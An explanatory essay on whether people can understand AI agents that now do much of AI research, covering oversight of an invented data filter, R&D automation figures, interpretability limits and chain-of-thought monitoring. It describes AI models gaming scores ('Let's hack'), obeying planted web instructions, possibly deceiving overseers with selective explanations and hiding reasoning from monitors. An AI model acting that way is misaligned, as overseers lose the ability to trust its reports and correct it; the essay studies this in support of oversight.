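# Can people understand the decisions of advanced AI systems well enough to judge what those systems build?

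## What it takes to judge what an AI system builds

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. ChatGPT and Claude both run on language models. Developers usually train such a model further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes whatever earned a high score more likely. An agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a code editor or a web browser, and permission to take many steps on its own. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) quotes a more demanding definition from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's classic textbook, in which an agent is a program that runs autonomously over a long period, adapts to change, and creates goals as well as pursuing them. Kolt thinks today's systems are only gradually beginning to fit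 that definition.

Training sets billions of numbers inside a language model, and the model's behaviour comes from arithmetic on those numbers rather than from code that someone wrote line by line. A system's decision procedure is the computation that leads from its situation to its choice, whether or not anyone can describe it. At present, people can rarely describe it in full. That mattered less when the choices concerned the wording of an email, but AI companies now give agents a good part of the work of building the next AI systems. The overseer is the person or group who must approve, reject or correct that work. The question is whether overseers can understand these systems' decision procedures well enough to judge what the systems build and the research they pursue.

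Suppose a company that trains language models uses an automated researcher, meaning an AI agent that designs, runs and reports experiments with little human direction. The company trains its models on text from the web after removing the worst of it, such as spam, duplicates and gibberish. The agent proposes a new filter that scores every document and discards the lowest-scoring fifth. It trains a small model on the remaining text, and that model scores two points higher on the company's standard tests than a small model trained on text from the old filter. The agent describes this result in a short, clear report. An overseer must decide whether to use the new filter for the company's next large model, which will take months and a great deal of money to train.

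### What there is to understand

The overseer could want to know three different things about the filter the agent built. The first is what it does, including which documents it throws away and what a model trained without them will be worse at. The second is why the agent built it that way, for instance why it gives short sentences lower scores and favours pages with numbered steps. The third, which the first two don't explain, is why the agent chose this filter over the alternatives, including the filters it tried and dropped and the projects it never started.

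A person can fully answer one of these questions and none of the others. A competent engineer might read the filter's code in an afternoon and know exactly what it does to any document, but still not know why numbered steps are good, or whether the agent tried three filters or three hundred before finding that this one did best.

Understanding also has levels. Predicting a choice means saying what the system will do in a new case. Explaining a choice means identifying what in the situation and in the system's computation produced it, and so what would have had to be different for the system to choose otherwise. Judging a choice means deciding whether it was good by the overseer's standards, not the system's.

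People can predict what an agent will do, explain why it does it, or judge what it builds without being able to do the other two. Someone who has watched the agent for a month may correctly predict that it will propose whichever filter scores highest, without knowing how it comes up with the candidates. Someone else may have a decent explanation (reinforcement learning rewarded the agent for raising test scores, so it looks for things that raise them) without knowing whether those scores track anything the company wants. And an overseer could judge the filter with no explanation at all, by training two models, giving both to users for a few weeks, and seeing which one serves them better. The overseer's job is to judge, and much of the disagreement in this field is over how much predicting and explaining that requires.

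### Judging the work, or judging how it came about

Output-focused evaluation examines the work itself. For the filter, this means reading the code, looking through a few hundred of the discarded documents, and testing the resulting model on questions the agent never had access to. Process-focused evaluation examines the system and the method that produced the work. Here the overseer would go through the log of every experiment, read whatever reasoning the agent wrote down, ask how the company trained the agent, and look up how the agent's earlier proposals turned out. People already evaluate human work in both ways. For example, engineers load-test a new bridge, and the state also licenses the engineers.

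Evaluating the output can mostly show what the agent built, but it mostly can't show why the agent chose this filter over the alternatives, because the alternatives are not in the output. The number of alternatives it tried can greatly change the chance that luck alone would produce a good result. Suppose the new filter is no better than the old one, and random variation in a filter's measured gain follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point. A worthless filter will then show a gain of two points or more about 2.3% of the time. If the agent tried three worthless filters, and their results varied independently, the chance that at least one showed such a gain is 1 − 0.977³, or about 7%. If it tried three hundred, the chance is 1 − 0.977³⁰⁰, or about 99.9%.

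The code, the report and the two points can be identical in both cases. An overseer who has only the report can't tell the cases apart. Reading the log would reveal the difference, and so would a fresh run, since this kind of luck seldom repeats. More work on the output can therefore sometimes make up for not knowing the process. Knowing the process makes up less reliably for not checking the output. An agent may follow a faultless method, log everything, and still produce a filter that removes most of the text in some minority dialect that the tests don't cover.

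### Where the choices are

The agent made many separate choices in building the filter. The most useful list of such choices so far is in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. O\*NET is a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs down into tasks, and economists use it to study automation. Epoch AI found its entries far too broad for AI research and wrote a finer list of over sixty tasks in six phases. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has since adopted that list to sort its own agents' work. The middle column here roughly follows the summary of the phases in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), and the right-hand column applies them to the invented filter.

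| Phase | What it covers | A choice in the filter case |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | To work on filtering at all, and not on something else |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Which features of a document lower its score |
| Build | Code and datasets | Which shortcuts the code takes on very long documents |
| Run | Training and test runs, hardware, serving models to users | How large a trial model to train, and for how long |
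| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployments, outside work | Whether two points is a gain or noise |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Which of the failed filters to mention in the report |

The finished filter mainly reflects the design and build rows. The overseer's decision whether to adopt the filter is in the top row, and that decision depends on what came from the bottom two rows. When a company says that people still make the decisions, those people may be basing them on an analysis and a report that an agent wrote.

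Epoch AI split its tasks most finely where the work calls for "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a promising training recipe, because people seem to disagree about those tasks in particular. It also concedes that the list could become outdated, because future systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research at all, and a list of human tasks would miss that work.

### Who makes the choices now

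OpenAI reported on 6 September 2026 that, by mid-August, agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total had been below the human one. The company also said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that people can direct through a clearly specified piece of research that would take a skilled researcher up to a few days. The 3.1 figure measures running time, not how much the agents got done, let alone how many of the choices they made.

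OpenAI sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's phases. It measured the output in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, technical help and monitoring of runs notably so, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the output. Over the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI writes that people still set its research priorities, choose which ideas and results to follow up, and decide when to scale up, pause or release a system.

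This is decent evidence that people at OpenAI still control what the top row of the table describes, but a token count is a poor measure of that control. "Try filtering the data differently" takes half a dozen tokens, while the code for the filter takes thousands, so people could write very little of the text and still provide much of the direction. In somewhat under half of those successes, nobody intervened. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded, counted only those where it could find out the true result, and acknowledges that its usage data cover most but not all of what its agents do.

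Anthropic, which makes Claude, measured something else. On 17 September it introduced an R&D Automation Index, which rates the company's AI research and development on a scale that Epoch AI had drawn up along with its task list. The scale runs from 0, where people do not use AI for the task, through marginal help (1) and assistance (2), to these three:

- At level 3 the AI "collaborates". It does large chunks under close direction, and a human makes the calls and stitches the pieces together.
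- At level 4 it "leads". It completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a human supervises, corrects its course and approves the output.
- At level 5 it is autonomous, with little or no human involvement from start to finish.

Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and no area Anthropic measured had reached level 5. Anthropic based these ratings on internal work records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*.

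Level 4 is almost exactly the filter case, since the agent does most of the task and a human approves the result. So about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research now depends on people being able to judge work they mostly did not do. The index does not measure how well they judge it. The overall share also doesn't show whether Claude was leading on bug fixes or on choosing what to study next.

OpenAI and Anthropic each reported on themselves using measures they chose. Their figures can't be compared because OpenAI counted hours and text, while Anthropic rated who was directing the work. Epoch AI calls ratings on its own scale quite subjective.

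Most of the newer figures are for Anthropic. In an October study, the company found that by August the agents its employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs* reports that these agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a human to answer, which suggests that many decisions still had to wait for a person.

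METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the nearest thing to an outside check. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent eleven weeks on the investigation. It concluded that human researchers remain in control and that most of the speed-up in Anthropic's AI R&D comes from their using AI as a research assistant. It also saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon" (quoted in The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*). Anthropic's models were improving at about 1.9 times their earlier rate.

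METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted material was open to more than one reading. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions as a way to keep a roadmap from other developers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which he also accepts that they make METR's work harder for others to check. Readers outside the company therefore have to trust METR where they previously had to trust Anthropic, which is an improvement, but they still cannot fully check the evidence themselves.

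There is less doubt about whether AI systems are getting better at research decisions than about how good they are now. Anthropic has compared its models with its researchers at picking the next step in a research session. According to a summary at gentic.news, the best model's choice beat the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The summary still lists choosing problems as a human strength. On 10 November Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met a threshold in its own safety policy, the point at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of improvement in AI capabilities. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports from the filing that Anthropic based this determination on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had seen current models do.

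Views differ on what will happen to human overseers if agents keep taking over the work in the later rows of the table and start taking over the top row. One view is that people will lose the understanding they need, because the systems will work too fast, and with ideas too foreign, for anyone to follow. Another is that tools for inspecting models, together with help from other AI systems, will keep people's understanding good enough for oversight. A third is that people don't need that understanding wherever they can check results, so if the filter reliably produces better models, people don't have to know why.

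## How far a decision procedure can be understood in principle

Some people think mathematics guarantees that human understanding of AI systems will reach a limit. The best-known result they can cite is Rice's theorem. In 1953 the logician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no general method can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, if some programs have that property and others lack it. Behaviour here means what the program computes, not how its code is written. A computer can count the lines in any program, but it can't always determine whether the program will ever do something harmful.

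### No single method can check every program

The proof relies on an older one. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no method can decide, for every program, whether that program eventually stops or runs forever. (If someone had such a method, they could write a program that applies it to itself and then does the opposite of what the method predicts.)

No checker can always tell whether a program will ever commit a given forbidden act, such as deleting a company's backups. If such a checker existed, someone could use it to find out whether any program P stops. They would build a new program that first runs P, sealed off so that P can't touch the backups, and then deletes the backups. The new program deletes the backups if and only if P stops, so checking it for the deletion would show whether P stops. Turing showed that no method can do this for every program.

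This rules out a single method that works on every program, including programs written to defeat it, but it doesn't prevent anyone from working out what a particular program does. Suppose the code for the automated researcher's filter works through a fixed list of documents. An engineer can prove that this code stops, and that it never deletes the backups, because it contains no instruction that could.

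A checker can also return a third answer, "can't tell", and the company can refuse to run any program that gets it. Engineers can then write programs that are easy to check, for instance by using only loops that repeat a fixed number of times. But the company will reject some harmless programs.

Rice's theorem does not apply to a language model with a limit on the length of its input and output. Such a model does a limited amount of arithmetic for each token, so it always finishes, and in principle someone could learn everything it will ever do by running it on every possible input. No one could do this in practice, because even if inputs are only 1,000 tokens long, a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, possible inputs, while the observable universe contains around 10⁸⁰ atoms.

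A decision procedure is easier to understand when its structure lets one argument cover many inputs. The filter's code has this kind of structure, since every document goes through the same few steps. Rice's theorem doesn't settle whether the billions of numbers inside the agent that wrote the filter have any comparable structure.

### What a short explanation leaves out

Another argument concerns the length of explanations. There are only 2ⁿ different strings of n bits, so an explanation of n bits can distinguish at most 2ⁿ decision procedures. A 100,000-word book is roughly five million bits. A model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training sets), stored at 16 bits each, takes up 1.6 trillion bits, over 300,000 times as many as the book. This overstates the gap, because many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour. But unless the overstatement is enormous,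 the same book would fit a huge number of models that behave differently, and must omit whatever distinguishes them.

In algorithmic information theory, the Kolmogorov complexity of something is the length of the shortest program that produces it. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that a perfect explanation of a model needs at least the Kolmogorov complexity of the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. This is almost true by definition, because a simpler explanation that always gave the right output would be a program for the model shorter than the shortest one. The proof also doesn't show that the error is large, since the explanation could be wrong about only one document in a trillion.

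*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) proves a related result for generative systems whose output involves chance. If the relation between inputs and outputs is complicated, such a system can't both predict well and have short explanations that are completely faithful to it. The relation is usually complicated where people use large models.

However, Kolmogorov complexity is a poor measure of how hard something is to understand. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess purely by playing against itself. The rules of chess, the training code and the starting point of the random number generator are therefore almost enough to reproduce the finished network, and they would fit in a short book. This makes AlphaZero simple by Kolmogorov's measure, but someone who had read that book still wouldn't know why AlphaZero made a particular move.

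An overseer needs to know whether the part an explanation leaves out would have changed the decision. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, imagines a lender whose neural network uses a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation that lists all hundred, with the network's weights, is useless to the applicant. An explanation that names only the top two is readable but inaccurate, because the other 98 also counted and might have changed the result.

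The lender can investigate whether the other 98 facts could have reversed the approval. Suppose the system adds up points and approves any total above zero. If the two facts named in the explanation contribute 5 points and the other 98 could together subtract at most 3, the two named facts are enough to guarantee approval. If the other 98 could subtract 8 points, they could have reversed the approval, and the explanation has left out something important.

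### The cost of finding the part that matters

If a decision procedure is a simple sum, anyone can work out on paper which facts settle a decision. In a neural network the facts interact, which makes this a hard computational problem. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) works out how hard many problems of this kind are.

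The research mostly concerned circuits, which are subsets of a network's neurons, the small units that do its arithmetic. A circuit is sufficient for a behaviour if its neurons reproduce that behaviour with all the others switched off. A small sufficient circuit would be very useful to an overseer, who could study a few dozen neurons and ignore the rest. But a network of only 1,000 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets, or about 10³⁰¹. No one can try them all, so finding the circuit requires a shortcut.

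For most of the circuits people would like to find, there is probably no fast method that always works. Finding a sufficient circuit below a given size for a single input is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case without the running time growing impractically fast as the network grows, and most computer scientists believe none exists. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem is in a class that is probably harder still. Finding circuits remains hard even if the network is shallow or the circuit only has to be close to the smallest. The lender's problem, finding the fewest facts that settle a decision, is hard even for a network with one hidden layer (one layer of neurons between the input and the output).

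Adolfi and colleagues also found useful problems that a computer can solve quickly. One is to find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour on a given input, along with one neuron whose removal breaks the circuit. The circuit may include any number of unnecessary neurons. The computer switches neurons off one at a time until the output changes. The neurons that were on just before the change form the circuit, and the last one switched off is the one whose removal breaks it. The overseer doesn't learn which of the other neurons matter, or whether the same circuit would work on the next input.

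Adolfi and colleagues think this explains a common disappointment in interpretability, the research that explains a model's behaviour from the computation inside it. Circuits that look right on the inputs researchers tried can go wrong on others. One popular method removes a network's components one by one and keeps those whose removal makes a noticeable difference. This method runs quickly, so instead of solving the hard problem it probably finds circuits of the easy kind, which can fail in this way.

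These worst-case results show that no fast method works on every network, assuming that NP-complete problems have no fast solution, as most computer scientists believe. They don't show that fast methods must fail on the networks companies train, which might have some internal structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the experiments so far count against it. They proved their results for multi-layer perceptrons, plain networks in which each layer feeds the next. Language models contain such networks as components, so the difficulty carries over at least to the search for circuits neuron by neuron. Adolfi and colleagues still think people should try to interpret networks, and they recommend looking for more questions that are both useful and quick to answer.

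### Yampolskiy's thesis

Yampolskiy draws a much stronger conclusion than these theorems support. He argues that some decisions of a superintelligent system will be unexplainable, meaning no explanation of them can be both 100% accurate and comprehensible. He also argues that some will be incomprehensible, meaning no human could completely understand any 100% accurate explanation of them. He exempts narrow systems, such as a program that plays tic-tac-toe, and expects a spectrum of systems between those and the ones nobody can explain.

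One of his arguments is a version of the compression argument. Any decision, together with the model and data behind it, can be written as a number, and no method can shorten every number without losing information. That is correct, and most long numbers can't be shortened by much. But it doesn't show that the systems people train are like those numbers, and AlphaZero isn't, because its recipe is short.

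Yampolskiy also argues from the limits of human minds. Adults simplify heavily or make something up when a five-year-old asks where babies come from, and he expects the gap between a superintelligence and the smartest human to be wider than the gap between adult and child. He predicts that people won't be able to understand concepts that require an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever scored that high. There may well be ideas that no person could grasp, but IQ is a bad way to identify them. It ranks people relative to each other, so a score of 250 doesn't correspond to any particular set of ideas. People also come to understand difficult things by working in groups over years, with paper and software, and an individual IQ test doesn't measure that.

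Yampolskiy's argument from Gödel's incompleteness theorem is weaker. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof. Yampolskiy maps an AI's decisions onto mathematical statements and its explanations onto proofs, and concludes that some decisions have no explanation. But the record of the computation gives a complete causal history of every decision a computer makes, though there may be no proof that the decision was right.

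Yampolskiy treats explaining a decision and proving it correct as the same thing, because his ideal explanation is a proof of correctness. His example is a chess program that justifies giving up its queen by showing a forced checkmate in twelve moves. Researchers can rarely prove that their own decisions are correct. For example, nobody can prove, before training a large model, that a new data filter is the best choice.

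Yampolskiy's thesis depends mostly on his demand that explanations be 100% accurate. He notes that people don't meet this standard either. They can't say how they recognise faces, and in experiments, patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated made up reasons for what they had just done. He takes this as support, since it suggests that all sufficiently complex minds are unexplainable. But it also counts against him, because people judge each other's research all the time without perfectly accurate accounts of each other's thinking, so the lack of such accounts can't be enough to make judgement impossible. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* also proves a limit, yet it recommends that the field pursue useful explanations that are not completely faithful.

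Yampolskiy considers whether an AI could restrict itself to decisions it can explain. He objects that its decisions would then be worse, and says developers should discourage this. An overseer could reasonably disagree. If a filter that nobody can follow gains two points, and one that an engineer can read in an afternoon gains 1.8, the company might be glad to give up the extra 0.2 points.

Yampolskiy's worry about deception is harder to answer, and it doesn't depend on a theorem. If every usable explanation leaves something out, an AI system that explains itself chooses what to leave out. He expects advanced systems to be able to produce convincing lies tailored to a particular listener's limits. In the lender's case, the protection was to work out how the other 98 facts could have affected the decision. An overseer who can't do something similar is relying on the system to have left out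 only what doesn't matter.

### Expecting a win without predicting the moves

People can sometimes foresee where a decision procedure will lead even when they can't follow it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this "Vingean uncertainty", after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who found that he couldn't write convincingly about characters much smarter than himself. If you play chess against someone far better than you, you can't predict every move they will make, because if you could, you could play just as well yourself. But you can still be very confident that you will lose.

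In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion at Go, a board game with far more possible positions than chess. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned entirely from playing itself. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating as 5,185, while no human has ever passed 3,900. The usual Elo formula converts the difference between two players' ratings into each player's odds of winning. By that formula, a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero.

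AlphaGo's individual moves can be harder to understand than the procedure that produces them. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a move from one of its games against Lee Sedol. AlphaGo had calculated that the probability of a human choosing that move was one in 10,000.

Experts who can't see how a machine could have found a move may also misjudge where the move came from. Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, accused IBM's team of cheating when its computer Deep Blue surprised him in their 1997 match. According to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, he stood by the accusation for nearly 20 years.

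Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, presents a similar idea as an impossibility proof. He claims that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its final goals. People can still predict some of the actions, because the claim only rules out doing so precisely and consistently. A person with a copy of the system can also often find out what it would do by running it on the same input, which doesn't require them to be any smarter.

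Confidence about the outcome depends on knowing the goal of the system's choices. Developers built chess programs to win, everyone agrees on what winning is, and players who trust a program can point to its record. The automated researcher's skill at raising test scores is a good reason to expect its filter to raise the score, but not to expect users to prefer the resulting model. If overseers are wrong about a system's goal, more skill makes its choices harder to predict without making a good outcome any more likely.

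### What players have learned from superhuman programs

None of these arguments settles how much people can learn from a system that outperforms them. Researchers have studied this most closely in chess and Go, where programs have been far better than people for years.

Human players and chess programs share at least some concepts. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the activity inside AlphaZero's network, although the program had never seen a human game and nothing in its training favoured human-like play. The overlap may be more limited than this suggests. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre in its early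 layers with up to 85% accuracy, but in the deeper layers, which contribute most to its strength, accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%. The human concepts fade in those layers, but this doesn't show that people couldn't learn whatever replaces them.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human players didn't already have, without deciding beforehand what those concepts might be. They defined a concept as a direction in the network's internal numbers that separated the lines of play AlphaZero preferred from those it rejected. They kept only concepts that were new compared with human play and that they could teach to another version of the network by showing it examples.

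Four grandmasters first solved chess positions that illustrated the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's choices in such positions, and finally solved new positions built on the same concepts. All four did better on the final positions than on the first ones. They learned from examples, so Schut and colleagues never had to put the concepts into words.

The AlphaZero study by Schut and colleagues shows that people at the very top of a field can learn something from inside a machine that no human taught it. The study can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge they could learn, because the researchers discarded the concepts that failed the teaching test before any grandmaster saw them. Four players are also too few to estimate how large the benefit would usually be, and some of the improvement may have come from practice.

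The evidence from Go covers far more people. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed over 5.8 million moves that professionals played in the first 60 moves of games between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they had KataGo, a superhuman Go program, simulate 10,000 continuations, and compared the chance of winning after the human's move with the chance after the program's best move. The quality of human play changed comparatively little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other strong programs in 2017.

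Players also began to leave known sequences earlier, and their novel moves got better. Before 2016, the move that made a game unlike any earlier game scored 0.61 points lower on the quality index than other moves. Afterwards, these novel moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, so the difference nearly disappeared.

This might only mean that professionals had memorised the program's moves. Shin and colleagues tested that in several ways:

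- About 60% of the human moves differed from the program's best move, and the quality of those moves rose too.
- By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that no earlier game contained, which makes memorising the right reply practically impossible. Play still improved between moves 21 and 50.
- Players also got better at responding just after an opponent had departed from the program's best move, where a memorised sequence would no longer help.

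Copying still explains part of the change. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* points to a steep rise since 2017 in how often professionals choose the same move as such a program. But the three tests make it unlikely that copying explains all of the change.

*Computers and chess masters*, a review of how AI has changed elite play, also offers decent evidence that the programs caused the improvement. In a natural experiment it describes, Go players serving in the Korean army had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The review reports that the quality of decisions levelled off in under two years, about two percentage points above where it had been, and that younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

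Two points is a real gain for professionals, but it leaves them far behind the programs. It also measures how well people play, not whether they know why a program chose a particular move. A professional who has learned better habits from KataGo may still be unable to tell whether its next strange move is brilliant or a mistake.

Research lacks most of what made this learning possible. The rules of Go never change, both players see the whole board, and each game ends with a winner. Students can play thousands of games and find out within hours whether a new idea works. Schut and colleagues say new knowledge is easier to validate in chess than in science. The company in the filter example may train only a few large models a year, and its tests may not measure what it cares about. No equivalent of KataGo can score 5.8 million past research decisions against the best alternative.

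AlphaZero was rewarded for winning games, and grandmasters' opinions of its moves had no effect on that reward. But companies often train language models on human ratings of their answers, so an automated researcher may have learned how to explain itself partly from what people found convincing.

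## Reading the reasoning that a model writes down

An automated researcher usually writes out its reasoning before it writes its report. A reasoning model is a language model trained to reason in writing, often at length, before it answers or acts. This written reasoning is called its chain of thought. For the agent that built the data filter, it might run to hundreds of pages about which ideas to try, what each result meant and why the next experiment looked worthwhile.

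A language model writes one token at a time. It runs all the text so far, including its own output, through its network, picks the next token, adds it to the end and repeats. The chain of thought is the tokens it writes before the answer. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write reasoning that leads to high-scoring answers.

In the purest form of this training, nobody scores the reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the main reason to read the reasoning. Penalising a model for saying in its answers that it means to cheat will tend to remove such statements from the answers, but it doesn't directly train the model to leave them out of its reasoning.

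### Why some reasoning has to be written

On hard enough problems, a model can't reach the answer without writing out intermediate steps. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which process text through a fixed stack of layers. While a transformer computes its next token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A later layer's result can reach an earlier layer only if the model writes it as a token and then reads that token.

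Suppose a model has 100 layers, each layer can do one step of a calculation, and each step depends on the result of the one before. Without writing anything down, the model can do at most 100 steps. To do 1,000, it has to write down an intermediate result at least nine times. The text serves as its working memory, as paper does for a person doing long division.

People may not be able to read this working memory, even though the architecture guarantees that it exists. A model could in principle use ordinary words with private meanings. Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly don't, because they first learned language from human text and still use words roughly as people do.

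Models also write out a lot of reasoning they don't need. A model can add 17 and 25 without writing anything, for example, but may still write out the sum. Korbak and colleagues therefore distinguish the necessity of thinking out loud from the propensity to do it. The agent in the filter case would probably need to write out its reasoning to plan and compare forty training runs. But it might score pages with numbered steps higher without writing any reasoning.

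The difference matters most when the overseer finds nothing. A chain of thought with no trace of a plan is some evidence against sabotage that would take long planning, but very weak evidence against sabotage that would take none. Even on a hard task, a model may write down the harmless part of its reasoning and do the rest inside the network. Korbak and colleagues think many of the most severe harms, especially those that involve avoiding detection, would require extended reasoning, but they leave the question open.

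### Faithfulness and monitorability

A chain of thought is faithful if it accurately represents the computation that led to the answer. It is monitorable to the extent that a reader can use it to predict or detect properties of the model's behaviour. A chain of thought can leave out much of the computation and still contain what a reader needs. Even an accurate one can be useless if it's written in a notation nobody understands.

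Anthropic tested faithfulness in April 2025 by giving two models hints about how to answer test questions. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in an average of 25% of the cases where it used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. But Exame also describes work from July 2026 by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who showed that a hint can influence the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed to mention the hint counted as faithful on other measures.

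Monitorability is usually enough for an overseer. To find out whether the agent designed its filter around the company's tests, the overseer needs a text that reveals this, even if the text misstates or omits many other things.

### An opportunity that developers could lose

Korbak and colleagues are about forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. They support reading chains of thought partly because it has already exposed problems. When models exploited flaws in their scoring or followed instructions planted on a web page, their reasoning often showed this explicitly, in phrases such as "Let's hack". Reading the reasoning has also revealed goals that a model had not yet acted on, and tests that measured the wrong thing because of a software bug or because the model remembered the answers.

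They call the opportunity fragile because it depends on how developers currently train models, and several ordinary engineering decisions could end it:

- Much more reinforcement learning on outcomes could make the text drift away from readable English, since nothing in such training rewards readability.
- Developers could start scoring the reasoning directly, for instance to make it shorter or more polite. It might then reflect the model's decisions less well.
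- Training that makes answers look good can affect the reasoning too, because largely the same parameters may produce both.
- New architectures could let a model carry its intermediate results forward as numbers, with no need to put them into words.

Scoring a model's reasoning might teach it to reason more safely, and Korbak and colleagues accept that this benefit could sometimes justify a small loss of monitorability. They ask developers to measure monitorability, publish the results, and take them into account when deciding what to train and release.

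Much of this became the industry's stated position in January 2026, when the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, published its *Issue Brief* (2026). The brief recommends standard evaluations and asks developers to treat monitorability as a key safety feature. It also advises them, all else equal, not to train chains of thought to "look nice" and to prefer architectures that need written reasoning. "All else equal" leaves a developer under commercial pressure a lot of room, and the brief says explicitly that other considerations may override its advice.

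The brief does not ask companies to publish the reasoning itself, because public scrutiny would give them a motive to clean it up. Outsiders therefore depend on whatever the companies measure and report. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes a compromise in which developers give outside evaluators access to the reasoning and publish four indicators. Its audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none disclosed all four. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wants companies to have outsiders verify how much sequential computation their models can do without writing anything. In the invented 100-layer model, that would be 100 steps.

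### How OpenAI measures monitorability

The most detailed public measurements are in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which uses 13 evaluations with 24 test environments between them. In each, a monitor reads a record of what another model did and tries to detect some property of its behaviour. The monitor is itself a language model, since agents write far more than people could read. The evaluations are of three types:

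- An intervention evaluation changes one thing in the model's situation and asks whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning why the behaviour changed. With the filter, a tester could run the agent once with the company's test questions in its files and once without them.
- A process evaluation uses a problem with only a few valid solutions, such as a mathematical problem that requires particular theorems. Experts list the possible routes, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
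- An outcome-property evaluation uses some property of the result that testers can check independently, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The monitor has to predict that property from the reasoning or the actions.

OpenAI scores the monitor with a measure called g-mean², the square of the geometric mean of two rates:

g-mean² = true-positive rate × true-negative rate

The true-positive rate is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, and the true-negative rate is the share of cases without the property that it does not flag. A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and does not flag 90% of honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Flagging cases by coin flip scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and so does one that flags nothing. If only one run in a hundred involved cheating, the monitor that flags nothing would still be right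 99% of the time.

A monitor with a good score can still raise many false alarms. Suppose the monitor that scores 0.72 reads 10,000 runs, and the agent cheated in 100 of them. It catches 80 of those but also flags 990 honest runs, so only about one alarm in thirteen is correct. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much trouble a false alarm causes. Korbak and colleagues note that even a monitor with many false alarms can be useful when it's easy to have the model try again.

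At the end of 2025, OpenAI found that most leading reasoning models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Results varied by behaviour, and were very poor on one test of whether a monitor could spot reasoning about sycophancy, which is when a model shifts its behaviour to please the user.

Models that reasoned at greater length were generally easier to monitor. This fits the idea of working memory, since a longer text holds more intermediate results. OpenAI's researchers used this to get more reasoning from a model after it had finished. They asked it follow-up questions, such as whether it had used a hint in a meaningful way, and gave the monitor the reasoning the model wrote before replying. This helped the monitor, especially when the original reasoning was short. Reading only the replies helped less, so the reasoning contained more useful information than the replies did.

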